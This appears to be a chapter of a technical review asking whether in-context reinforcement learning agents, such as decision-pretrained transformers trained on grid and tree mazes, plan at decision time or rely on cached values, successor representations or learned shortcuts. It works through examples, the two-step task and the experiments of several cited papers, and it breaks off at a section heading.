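# Do In-Context Reinforcement Learning Agents Plan or Use Cached Strategies?

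## What counts as planning in an agent that learns from its context

In-context reinforcement learning is the ability of a neural network to improve at a new task from experience in its input, without changes to its weights. Researchers usually produce it by training one network on many related tasks, such as mazes with different landmarks and goals. At test time, the network receives its current position and a record of earlier exploration in an unfamiliar maze, then outputs a move. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained transformers that often went straight to a reward after it had appeared only once in the record.

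An agent that learns from its context may plan its way through a maze by working out where each move leads and picking the route that ends at the reward. But it could make the same moves by using a number stored for each place, or by following a rule of thumb that happened to work in the training mazes. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has long had names for these alternatives. However, researchers coined them for algorithms whose steps anyone can read, and the steps inside a trained network are not written down.

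### One choice in a small maze

The standard description of a task in this field is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (places in the maze, say), a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s) for arriving in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that where the agent goes next depends only on its present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with the next reward at full weight, the one after it multiplied by γ, the following one by γ², and so on. Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. These conventions follow *Predictive representations*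 (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the ways an agent can store predictions.

An agent starts at A in a maze with six places and can go left to B or right to C. B leads to two dead ends, D and E, and C leads only to a third, F. D holds food worth 10, F holds food worth 5, and the other places hold nothing. A visit ends at any dead end. With γ = 0.9, Q(A, left) under the best policy is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Q(A, right) is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent should go left.

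An agent can arrive at these numbers without any map. Q-learning, the textbook method, keeps a table of Q entries and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η δ, where δ = R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here η is a learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose the table starts at zero, η is 0.5, and the agent walks from A through B to D. The step from A to B changes nothing, because B holds no food and its entries are still zero. The step from B to D raises Q(B, to D) from 0 to 5. The second walk raises Q(A, left) to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and a third raises it to 4.5. After enough walks down both sides, the entries for A settle at 9 and 4.5. The agent then chooses at A by comparing these two numbers, without considering B, D or the food. This is a model-free strategy. Its numbers are a cached computation, a result that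 the agent worked out earlier, stored, and now reads when it needs to decide.

Model-based planning reaches the same choice by using the transitions directly. The agent has a world model, a representation of the states and of which state follows which, and runs it forward from A. Going left leads to B, where the exits lead to 10 and 0, and the better one is worth 9 after one discount. Going right leads to C and then F, for a value of 4.5. The agent needs to experience each passage only once to work this out, whereas Q-learning needed several walks. However, planning requires more computation at the moment of choice. Jensen (2023) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* that a search over all action sequences grows exponentially with its depth. In Jensen's simulations, the searching agent needed less experience than a Q-learner but far more computing time. Practical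 planners therefore often stop the search early and use stored values for the remainder, so a single decision can combine both strategies.

Suppose the dish at D is now emptied, and the agent discovers this while at D, without having walked there from A. The searching agent changes one entry in its model and turns right the next time it is at A. The Q-learner still turns left, because its stored values at A are still 9 for left and 4.5 for right. With η at 0.5, it takes three wasted walks just to bring Q(A, left) down to 4.5, equal to the value for right.

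Between the two lies the successor representation, and it matters a good deal for what follows, because it can pass for planning. The agent stores, for each state and action, how often it expects to visit every other state later on, with later visits discounted:

M(s, a, x) = expected sum over t of γᵗ × (1 if the state at step t + 1 is x, otherwise 0)

For an agent that usually goes from B to D, the entries for A and left are 1 at B, 0.9 at D and 0 at E. For A and right, they are 1 at C and 0.9 at F. To value an action, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward at that state and adds the results, Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) R(x), which again gives 9 and 4.5. (Jensen's version also counts the current state, which does not change the ranking of actions.) If the dish at D is emptied, the sum for left drops to 0 immediately, so this agent goes right as promptly as the planner did, without simulating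 any steps. Choices that look model-based can come from ordinary model-free learning applied to a successor representation, a point that *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* builds on.

Two other changes show the difference. If the passage from B to D is blocked and the food stays in place, a planner with an updated map goes right, but the successor agent goes left because its stored visits still put 0.9 at D. If the passages are unchanged and the food moves from D to E, the planner goes left and then to E. The successor agent did not habitually visit E, so its sum for left is 0 and it goes right for the smaller meal. The Q-learner now turns the correct way at A, because its stale 9 still favors left, and makes its mistake one step later. A single correct turn is therefore weak evidence of how an agent chooses.

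Psychologists apply the same contrast to people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants learned two chains of three stimuli, each ending in a reward. They then relearned only the ends of the chains, with either the rewards or the last stimuli swapped, before choosing between the two starting points. Jensen reports that people adapt more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as expected if they use a successor representation. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes a description of such behavior as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

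### Two loops of learning

Unlike the agents described so far, an agent in meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is not given an algorithm for the new task. An outer loop slowly trains one network over many tasks by adjusting its weights. The inner loop is whatever fast learning the trained network then does within a single task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) defines the outer objective as an expected loss over a distribution of tasks, measured after the learner has adapted to each. In the networks discussed here, the weights stay fixed during this adaptation, and only the network's activity changes as experience comes in.

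The approach took its present form in 2016 with recurrent networks, which carry internal activity from one step to the next. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network its last action and last reward as input, trained its weights with a standard model-free algorithm, and then froze them. In one task the agent chose among eleven levers. Nine gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact reward revealed which lever gave 5. The frozen network pulled the informative lever once, giving up immediate reward, and then pulled the best lever every time. The training algorithm does not itself contain this strategy. In other tasks, the network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the reward signal from its input, so the network was learning from its input. Duan and colleagues reported a closely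 related method, RL², in the same year.

Transformers became prominent in 2023. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "in-context reinforcement learning" to 2023 work by Laskin and colleagues, who trained a transformer on the complete learning histories of another algorithm. Lee and colleagues introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), the kind that Fang and Rajan use. A DPT receives past transitions from a task and a queried state, and is trained to predict the best action in that state. The outer loop is therefore supervised learning, without trial and error.

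The outer loop does not determine what the inner loop is. A DPT's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct action, so it depends only on the output. A network that searches and a network that looks things up receive the same loss if they assign the same probabilities, and gradient descent can settle on whichever it reaches first. We also cannot infer from a "model-free" training algorithm that the learned procedure is model-free, because the two can differ "in arbitrary ways", as Wang and colleagues remark.

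The transformer architecture also rules out few algorithms. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove that sufficiently deep transformers can approximate a broad class of step-by-step learners over a fixed number of steps, including Q-learning and planning with a learned model. Training can narrow the possibilities when an outer loop supervises the learning rule itself, but most in-context agents are not trained this way. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained a simplified transformer to imitate a teacher's updates. They proved that training converges to weights that carry out those updates if it starts close enough to the solution and the tasks are varied enough.

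Matching an agent's choices to a known algorithm does not show that its network runs that algorithm either. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own diagnostic, which only finds the closest candidate in a list. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* In bandit tasks (levers with unknown payouts, and no states to move between), their DPTs performed much like Thompson sampling, a method that draws a guess about the task from its current beliefs and acts on that guess. The order of the evidence does not affect Thompson sampling's action probabilities, but the transformers' probabilities shifted when Chen and colleagues rearranged it.

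A simpler possibility is that the agent has only learned to recognize tasks. Moeini and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that early meta-RL agents identified the training task most similar to the new one and acted as if they were in it. Such an agent might neither plan nor estimate values in any interesting sense.

### How a transformer uses its memories

A transformer turns each item in a sequence, called a token, into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention. The network computes a query vector q from token i, and a key vector k and a value vector v (unrelated to the value of a state) from every token j. It scales the match between q and each k and applies a softmax, which gives each j a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. Token i then receives the weighted sum of the v vectors. After attention, a small feed-forward network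 processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so every token has a continuous stream of activity from the input to the last layer. Information can cross from one stream to another only through attention. This makes the tests in later chapters possible, because an experimenter can remove the only direct path between two tokens by blocking attention between them.

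In Fang and Rajan's agents, each memory token holds one past transition (state, action, next state and reward). A query token holds the current state, padded with zeros, and the network's output at that token is the chosen action. A causal mask sets the attention weight from any token to later tokens to zero. Fang and Rajan put the query last, whereas Lee and colleagues had put it first, and they added another mask in training so that memory tokens never attend to a query token. The network therefore computes the memory tokens' representations without any information about which state the agent will have to act from.

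This arrangement lets us define "decision time" precisely as the computation in the query token's own stream. Everything in the memory tokens' streams counts as happening before it. The network computes both in a single pass, so "before" refers mainly to which computation can depend on which, rather than to clock time.

The information available to the query token also depends on the layer. In a three-layer network, its attention in layer 1 reads the memories as they came in, but by layer 3 those memories have already exchanged information twice. In the six-place maze, a token for the step from A to B could by then have received, from an earlier token for the step from B to D, the information that food lies beyond B. However, the mask prevents tokens from reading later ones. If the agent walked A, B, D only once, the A-to-B token cannot read the B-to-D token. The B-to-D token can read the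 A-to-B token, and would have to hold the combined information itself.

### Holding a model, using it, and searching it

The question of whether an agent "plans" combines at least three others, and their answers can differ for the same agent.

To have a world model, an agent must hold information about transitions. A layout of places on a plane is not enough, since coordinates do not show where the walls are. The successor representation is harder to classify. Carvalho and colleagues describe it as a compilation of the transition matrix that discards the individual transitions. For a fixed policy with transition matrix T, the successor representation over states is M = T(I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. If the entries of M are exact, this can be inverted to give T = (I + γM)⁻¹M. The policy's transitions are therefore recoverable in principle, although the agent that reads M never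 does this calculation. Similarly, an experimenter who recovers a maze's connections from a network's activity has not yet shown that the network uses them as connections.

One test of planning is whether the agent uses its predictive model to choose actions. Engineers who design planners keep prediction and choice separate. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) distinguishes a world model, which predicts the consequences of hypothetical actions, from a planner, which generates, evaluates and improves candidate sequences of actions. Its trained planner matched or beat the best existing ones with 9 simulated runs per decision, against 9,000 for the strongest competitor. If planners can differ this much in how they use predictions, the presence of a predictive model is little evidence of how an agent uses its predictions, or whether it uses them at all. A network might represent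 a maze in detail because this helped with something else in training, yet choose its moves without using that representation.

An agent can search before it has to choose. Jensen describes Dyna, an architecture that Sutton proposed in 1991, in which the agent applies Q-learning updates to imagined steps between real decisions. These steps can come from a learned model or a store of past transitions. In the example of the emptied dish at D, a Dyna agent with a learning rate of 1 replays the step from B to D, now worth 0, and then the step from A to B, which lowers Q(A, left) to 0. On its next visit to A, it compares 0 with 4.5 and goes right. This choice is as good as the searching agent's, and the agent worked out the consequences from a record of transitions. But it did that work before it reached A, where it only compared two stored values. Whether or not one calls this planning, a test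 limited to the moment of choice will detect only that comparison and miss the earlier updates.

Fang and Rajan argue that any path planning, whether it rolls forward step by step or joins segments in some cleverer order, must use at decision time information about the states between the agent and its goal. That inference looks sound for a search that starts when the query arrives, but their test for planning does not cover a search already completed through interactions among the memory tokens.

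The table lists what each strategy predicts for an agent whose memories already record some change in the maze. The predictions about behavior are the least strict. Q-learning adapts slowly because it corrects one entry per step, but a network that packed many such corrections into its layers would adapt faster. A simple model may also be able to decode a variable from the network's activity even if that variable doesn't affect the agent's choice. The predictions about retrieval bear most directly on search at decision time, but they don't cover how the retrieved material got into memory.

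| Strategy | Behavior after a change | Decodable variables | Memories needed at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search at decision time | Adapts at once to new rewards and new passages, within the depth of the search | Transitions, and the states along candidate routes | Transitions along the whole route, including its middle |
| Planning beforehand | Adapts if the work was finished before the query; otherwise acts on old results | Transitions during the earlier work; finished values or actions by the time of the query | Entries for the current state; the middle of the route is dispensable |
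| Stored values | Adapts slowly far from the change | The value of the current state or its actions, graded over the full distance to the goal | Entries for the current state |
| Successor representation | Adapts at once to many new rewards; fails when passages change or the best route leaves the old policy | Expected future visits from the current state | Visit predictions for the current state, and where the rewards are |
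| Stored answers and shortcuts | Succeeds while the regularities of the training tasks hold, and fails where they break | The answer itself, or the cue that stands in for it, such as the direction of the goal | The few memories that carry the answer or the cue |

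## Choosing the agent and the mazes

Experimenters can tell these strategies apart only in mazes where the strategies lead to different choices or use different memories. The choice of agent also matters, because a network's architecture limits which computations it can perform and which ones researchers can isolate. Several of Fang and Rajan's design choices make the network's internal activity easier to measure, but some of them also make search less useful.

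### Two mazes with new labels every time

The first task is a 5-by-5 grid with no inner walls and a reward hidden at one place. The second is a maze shaped like a binary tree with seven levels. The root leads to two child nodes, each of which leads to two more, and so on. A complete tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 places, but a task can use fewer.

The tree maze comes from an experiment in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Mice roamed a complex labyrinth, each making about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After only ten rewards, they made correct 10-bit choices, comparable to picking one option out of 1,024. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that this was 1,000 times the learning rate in standard two-choice experiments. Q-learning with one small correction per step does not learn this quickly,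 so the labyrinth is a natural place to look for a different kind of learning.

In every new task, each place has a new random code, a list of numbers that the network receives instead of a name or coordinates. The weights therefore cannot store a rule such as "from this code, go up", and the network has to learn from its context. However, the shape of the grid and the meaning of the moves stay the same across tasks, so a network could store the layout of the 25 places in its weights and use the context only to work out which code belongs to which place and where the reward is.

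Nearby places also tend to have similar codes, much as nearby spots in a room offer similar views. This is realistic, and it lets a network locate a state it has never visited. But it also means an agent could roughly estimate its distance from the reward by comparing the code of its current place with the code of the rewarded place, without using any recorded transitions. Fang and Rajan also tried uncorrelated codes, which remove this cue.

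In the grid, 21 of the 25 places were goals in training, 2 in validation and 2 in the final test. Success at the held-out goals shows that the network has not just memorized a route plan for each training goal. This is a mild test, though, because every place in a 5 by 5 grid has close neighbors, so a network that handles 21 goals needs to interpolate only slightly to handle the other 4.

### Training on the right answer

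Fang and Rajan trained their DPT with the method that Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. For each training example, the experimenter draws a task, collects a dataset D of transitions from it, picks a query state independently of D, and labels that state with an action from the task's optimal policy. In the original version, the network predicts the label after each additional transition, and its loss is

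L = − Σⱼ log p(a* | s_query, Dⱼ)

where Dⱼ contains the first j transitions and a* is the optimal action. The context can come from random wandering, from an expert or from another learning algorithm, since the label does not depend on how the data arose.

This is meta-RL only in a broad sense. In the standard form that *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, the outer loop improves the policies that the inner loop produces. A DPT is instead given the solution to each training maze and learns to reproduce it from partial evidence. This provides a strong training signal at every queried state, including states far from the reward, where ordinary reinforcement learning would give almost none. However, training requires these solutions as labels. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation, although they lost little performance when they took the labels from agents trained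 by ordinary reinforcement learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) addresses the case where good labels are not available.

The labels also contain information that the context may lack. Suppose the query is the root of a tree and the context contains no reward yet. The label still gives the correct child, because whoever produced it could see the whole maze. The network cannot infer the correct child from the context, so if both children are equally often correct in training, it minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of one half. This trains the network to assign probabilities that reflect the uncertainty left by the context.

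Lee and colleagues formalized this observation. They proved that if the network fits the training distribution exactly, its actions have the same distribution as those of posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to problems with several steps. For such problems, the proof requires the network to also see the states and actions of the current episode, which the ordinary DPT doesn't see.

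Chen and colleagues' bandit experiments showed that trained networks also depart from the ideal, and sensitivity to order is not the main reason. They built a version of the network whose output cannot depend on the order of its context. Its action probabilities still changed when they replaced each lever's rewards with different ones that had the same average, which should not affect an ideal sampler in their tests.

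The method works well in mazes. Lee and colleagues tested it in a 10 by 10 room with an invisible goal, training on 80 goals and holding out 20. Random behavior earned an average total reward of 1.1, while the DPT earned 61.5 when given records of that behavior. When the record contained a step onto the goal, the DPT took a direct path there. It also combined demonstrations of two tasks into a route for a third task that was absent from its training data.

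*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) later scaled up this approach, training a DPT with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in 10 domains, including robot control, building climate control and driving. Given 2,500 transitions of expert behavior, the model scored between 78% and 102% of the expert's level on unseen tasks in four of the domains, on a scale where random behavior scores zero.

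The original DPT's tokens include the next state, but Polubarov and colleagues dropped it because it made no difference to performance. They also shuffled the context during training and gave the network no information about position. Such a network never receives direct information about which observation followed which, although it may be able to infer the order from their similarity. Good performance from a DPT is therefore not evidence that it uses transitions. Fang and Rajan's agents do receive the next state in every memory token, so they have the transition data needed for a search, but further tests are needed to determine whether they use it.

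### A small transformer with the query at the end

Fang and Rajan's network has three layers. Each layer has four attention heads, which perform attention in parallel with different weights, and each token's stream is a vector of 512 numbers. The network is small enough to examine layer by layer, but three layers leave little room for a step-by-step search. If each layer extended a route by one transition, the search could not reach a goal more than three steps away. The most distant locations in the grid are opposite corners, which are 8 steps apart. In the full tree, they are bottom nodes on opposite sides of the root, which are 12 steps apart.

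A network could get further by joining longer segments. If the segments doubled in length at each layer, three layers would cover 8 steps, enough for the grid but not for the longest routes in the tree. The network might still be able to search, since a single layer can gather many memories at once and its feed-forward part can do some processing on the result. But because depth may limit search, failing to find it in three layers is little evidence about deeper networks. Fang and Rajan also tried six layers, which reduces this limitation but doesn't remove it.

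The network has no positional embeddings, the inputs that normally give a transformer each token's place in the sequence. Lee and colleagues had left them out because each token already holds a complete transition, so the order of the tokens usually does not matter. Without them, an agent has no direct input showing that one event came 20 steps before another. Order can still affect Fang and Rajan's network through the causal mask.

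Placing the query last and hiding it from the memories matters more. If an experimenter finds part of a route in a memory token of the original DPT, the network may have computed it for that particular query or prepared it for any query. In Fang and Rajan's network, only the second is possible.

This clean division helps the experimenter, but it also changes the problem the network has to solve. If the query came early, the network could concentrate on the memories relevant to one state. When the query comes last, the network has to process the memories so that they will be useful for any state that might come up, and only the query's own stream can do computation specific to that state. This favors preparing for many possible queries in advance over searching once a query arrives. If such an agent turns out to prepare its answers in memory, the mask may be part of the reason. Whether that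 preparation counts as planning is a separate question for a later chapter.

Fang and Rajan trained the network from five random seeds at each of two dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of a network's activity during training so that it relies less on any one of them). They chose the model to analyze by its performance on the validation tasks. This suits a study of how a competent agent works, because a badly trained network might have no coherent strategy to find. However, networks with the same score can work differently, and choosing the best one could favor whichever strategy scores highest. A mechanism found in the selected network is therefore firm evidence that training can produce it, but weaker evidence that training usually does.

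### Learning from a single reward

In the grid, the trained agent earned close to the maximum possible return once its context contained a single reward. Fang and Rajan compared it with two standard learners, tabular Q-learning and a deep Q-network. The deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q from a state's code. They trained both learners to convergence on the same experience that was in the transformer's context.

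Training to convergence makes this a much better comparison than a single pass through the data would. In the first chapter's maze, the Q-learner needed several walks because each walk moved the value of the food back by only one step. If it replays the same record repeatedly, the value spreads along every recorded route. In a maze without randomness, the finished table then holds the values that a planner would calculate from the recorded transitions if it treated untried actions as worthless, so the two would choose the same moves. If a transformer outperforms this table, that doesn't show that it plans, because it would also outperform a planner restricted to the same recorded steps.

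Such an agent would be using something that the record does not contain, probably what it learned in earlier mazes. When the Q-learner moves from place A to place B, it gets no entry for the move from B back to A, so it has to try that move separately. The transformer has seen many mazes in which every step could be reversed, and it can assume the same of a new one. The baselines start each maze without any earlier learning, so the comparison measures the benefit of the outer loop together with whatever the inner loop does.

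Sorting the queries by what the agent had experienced at the queried state makes the difference clearer. Fang and Rajan distinguished states that appear in the record before the reward, states that appear only after it, and states that never appear. Suppose the record is one continuous walk with one reward in it.

If the agent visited a state before reaching the reward, the record contains a route from that state to the goal. The route may be indirect, but a fully trained Q-table has a positive value for at least one action in that state. If the agent visited a state only after the reward, the recorded steps lead away from the goal. The table then has a route back only if the agent later returned to the reward or to a state it had visited before the reward. Otherwise, all the table's values for that state are zero, and an agent using the table has to guess. An agent that has learned that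 steps are reversible can still get back by retracing its steps.

The causal mask adds a second difference between these two groups, since only the memory tokens for later visits can contain information about the reward. If the agent chooses well from a state it saw only before the reward, either a later memory token or the query's own stream must have combined information about that state with information about the reward.

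A table has no entries for a state that never appears in the record. The transformer can do better only by using the correlated codes or regularities of the maze. If the codes were independent, the code of an unvisited place in the grid would show only that it is not one of the places already visited. Planning would not help, because the agent would not know where it was starting from. Good choices at unvisited states in the grid are therefore evidence that the network uses the similarity of codes. Such choices are weaker evidence in the tree because of the shape of the maze.

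### What each maze requires

In a grid without walls, the distance to the goal is the number of columns to cross plus the number of rows to cross, so any move that reduces either number is a best move. An agent three columns and two rows from the goal has ten shortest routes to choose from. Wherever the goal is, 16 of the 25 places share neither its row nor its column, and at each of them the agent has two best moves.

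The agent therefore needs only the direction to the goal, which it can get by subtracting its own position from the goal's. To do this, it must know where places are, and a network that learns this from new codes has learned something substantial. But it does not have to consider what lies between itself and the goal, because nothing there could change its choice.

The same action is best in most of the tree's states, although the tree looks much harder because only one route connects any two states and a single wrong turn leads into the wrong branch. When the reward is at a bottom node of the full 127-state tree, entering a child node is best only at the six states on the path from the root to the node just above the reward. One other state is the reward itself, and at the remaining 120, about 95% of the total, the best action is to go to the parent.

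An agent that followed this rule alone would score 95% on queries drawn evenly from all states, but it would never reach the reward because it would get no further than the root. The share of correct answers is therefore a poor measure of skill here, and the return from whole journeys is a better one. An agent that starts at the bottom of the wrong half of the tree must go up six times and then down six times, so left-right choices make up half of its moves even though they arise in only 5% of states. If it guessed at each of those six choices, it would reach the reward in one of every 64 attempts on average.

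Even these six choices don't require a search. If the recorded exploration starts at the root and eventually finds the reward, it must pass through all six places on the way. The last time it leaves each place before finding the reward, it must enter the correct child, because no other passage leads to the reward. An agent could therefore look up the action taken on that last exit and repeat it. Combined with "go to parent" everywhere else, this rule solves the whole maze. Repeating the last exit also leads to the goal in the grid, but possibly by a detour.

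The agent still has to recognize which places lie on the left-right path, which depends on where the reward is. So in the tree, the network must connect the reward to places up to six steps away. It can do this one place at a time while it processes the memories, without tracing a route from the query to the goal.

A maze can be designed so that heading straight for the goal fails. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* trained eight mice on four mazes in turn, each with 6 by 6 places. One was fully connected, like the open grid. Another had a layout optimized to distinguish as well as possible between heading straight for the goal and following the structure of the passages. With experience, the mice took fewer unnecessary steps in every maze, and they improved most in the optimized one, where heading for the goal is least reliable. A transformer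 that chose well in such a maze could not be relying on direction alone. It could still have stored a value for every place, because stored values account for walls as long as the walls do not move.

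## Testing behaviour alone

An agent's choices are the easiest evidence to collect about its strategy, because an experimenter can record them without examining the network's internals. Psychologists designed the two-step task so that planning would produce different choices from other strategies, and some researchers concluded from its results that meta-trained agents plan.

### The two-step task

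Daw and colleagues introduced the task in 2011, and Wang and colleagues gave a modified version to their recurrent agent. Each trial starts in state S1, where the agent takes action a1 or a2. Action a1 leads to S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25, and a2 reverses these probabilities. Each action's more likely transition is called common, and the other is called rare. One of the two second-step states gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The better state is chosen at random at the start of each ten-trial episode, but the transition probabilities never change.

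If S2 is the better state, a1 is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and a2 is worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. A planner and a simple Q-learner both learn to prefer a1, so the share of correct choices does not distinguish them well, but they react differently to a rare transition.

Suppose an agent values everything at 0.5. It takes a1, arrives at S3 by a rare transition, and receives the reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, an agent that credits rewards directly to the first action raises Q(a1) to 0.75 and leaves Q(a2) at 0.5, so it becomes more likely to repeat a1. A planner instead raises the value of S3 to 0.75, and then works out what each first action is worth:

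Q(a1) = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56

Q(a2) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69

The planner switches to a2, because a2 is the action that usually leads to S3.

The standard analysis measures the stay probability separately for four kinds of previous trial. The stay probability is the share of trials on which the agent repeats the first action it took on the previous trial.

| Previous trial | Agent that repeats rewarded actions | Planner |
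|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to stay |

Only the reward matters for the agent in the middle column, whereas for the planner the effect of the reward depends on the transition, which statisticians call an interaction. Wang and colleagues reported that their agent showed a "perfectly model-based profile", although they had trained its weights with a model-free algorithm.

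Later papers often cite this result as evidence of planning. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Been There, Done That* that the earlier agent had learned to execute model-based control, and Fang and Rajan contrast their own findings with both papers on this point. But Wang and colleagues were more cautious in their conclusion, noting that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task's states can produce the same pattern. They added, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". They thought more varied training could lead to more explicit planning, and cited recurrent networks that had learned to approximate dynamic programming (working out values backward from a goal) in random mazes.

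Their suspicion is reasonable given the task's reward probabilities. Within an episode, the only unknown is which second-step state is better. A reward at S2 multiplies the odds in favor of S2 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and so does a missing reward at S3. The other two outcomes divide the odds by 9. An agent can keep a running count, adding one for each outcome that favors S2 and subtracting one for each that favors S3. It takes a1 when the count is positive and a2 when it is negative. No strategy earns more reward on average, because every outcome is equally informative wherever the agent goes. The count doesn't use the transition probabilities. Since a1 usually led to S2 in every training episode, the outer loop could have stored "positive count, take a1" in the weights as a fixed response.

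Ritter and colleagues tested a recurrent agent with an added long-term memory, which stored the network's internal state at the end of each episode and restored it when a similar cue appeared. In their version of the two-step task, an episode was a single pass through the two steps, and the better second-step state changed with probability 0.1 each episode. Some episodes began with a cue from an earlier one. If the agent then reached the same second-step state as in the earlier episode, it always received the same reward as before. A planner with a good memory would recall which state the earlier episode reached and what reward followed, and use that reward to decide whether to choose the action most likely to reach that state or the one most likely to avoid it.

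To identify the agent's strategy, Ritter and colleagues fitted a choice model with four components. Two learned from the most recent episode, one by repeating rewarded actions and the other by planning, which took the transition into account. The other two did the same with the cued episode. The model converted a weighted sum of the four components' action values into choice probabilities. In the best fit, both components based on the most recent episode contributed to the agent's choices. When a cue was present, the planning component based on the cued episode also contributed. Vikbladh and colleagues had found the same pattern in people.

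This fit shows that how the agent used its long-term memory depended on where the earlier reward had occurred. The evidence for planning is weaker, because the fit can only attribute choices to the strategies it includes. Suppose the agent had a stored response for each of the four combinations of place and outcome, such as taking a1 after retrieving "S2, rewarded". As long as the transition probabilities stay the same, these responses match the planning component's choices, so the fit would attribute them to planning.

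### Agents that imitate a planner

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, built agents of this kind and ran them through the standard analyses. They were concerned about a change experimenters were making to the task. In the original version, common transitions have a probability of 0.7, each second-step state offers a further choice, and the reward probabilities drift between 0.25 and 0.75. With so much randomness, planning brings almost no extra reward. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the planner received a reward on 55.7% of trials and the agent that repeats rewarded actions on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, also found almost no benefit from planning over a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice.

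Experimenters therefore made the task more predictable, as Wang and colleagues did, citing Kool and colleagues. In Akam and colleagues' reduced version, common transitions have a probability of 0.8, each second-step state (a or b) offers a single action, and the reward probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, swapping every 50 trials. The planner now earns a reward on 64.9% of trials, and the agent that repeats rewarded actions earns one on 59.4%. But the change also makes the location of the last reward a much better clue to the next choice, so agents that imitate planning earn more rewards too.

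Even the agent that repeats rewarded actions now shows some of the planner's pattern, as a statistical side effect. When an agent has a strong preference, it is usually for the correct action. That action is also more likely to lead to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. These two kinds of trial therefore tend to occur when the agent already has a strong preference, which a single outcome rarely overturns. As a result, the agent repeats its choice more often after them, even though it ignores transitions. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known correction works, which is to add a predictor to the regression for whether the previous choice was correct. This removed the spurious interaction, while the planner's interaction shrank by about a third but remained clear. With the correction, none of the ordinary model-free learners they tried showed a positive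 interaction.

Their next two agents did. The reward-as-cue agent treats the place and outcome of the previous trial as a signal, much as an animal might treat a colored light. It uses ordinary model-free methods to learn which first action earns the most reward after each of the four signals. After a reward at a, it takes action A, which usually leads to a, and after a reward at b, it takes B. After no reward, it does the opposite. These responses stay the same when the rewards swap places, because only the signal changes.

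The latent-state agent is a better imitator. It assumes that either a or b is currently the good state and tracks the probability p that it is a. One trial with a surprise in it shows how it works:

1. The agent starts with p = 0.7 and takes A. A rare transition brings it to b, where it receives a reward.
2. A reward at b has probability 0.2 if a is the good state and 0.8 if b is. Bayes' rule gives p = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.
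3. The agent allows for a chance of 1 in 50 that the good state has just changed. This moves p only slightly, from 0.368 to 0.374.
4. Since b is now the likelier good state, the agent takes the stored response for that case, which is usually B.

The agent switched after a rare transition led to a reward, as a planner would, but it never worked out where B leads or used the transition probability of 0.8. Its choice also depends on earlier trials. If it had started with p = 0.9, the same outcome would have lowered p only to about 0.69, and it would have continued to take A.

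Akam and colleagues could still distinguish these agents from a planner, but stay probabilities alone were not enough. Looking several trials back identifies the reward-as-cue agent, because only the most recent trial affects its choice. For both the latent-state agent and the planner, the influence of past trials fades gradually. To separate those two, Akam and colleagues fitted a model of each agent to the choices of both, using 10 sessions of 10,000 trials per agent. Each model fitted its own agent's choices best, although the differences were small. The two agents earned about the same reward.

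This method suits neural networks in one respect, since an experimenter can run a network for as many trials as the fit requires, but the better fit shows only which of the two models the network resembles more. Training also favors stored responses that imitate planning. Akam and colleagues expected such responses to develop after long practice, and doubted that they explain most human results, because people typically complete about 200 trials and know the task's structure in advance. An outer loop provides a great deal of practice, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment the transitions stayed the same throughout.

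### Changing the transitions or the outcomes

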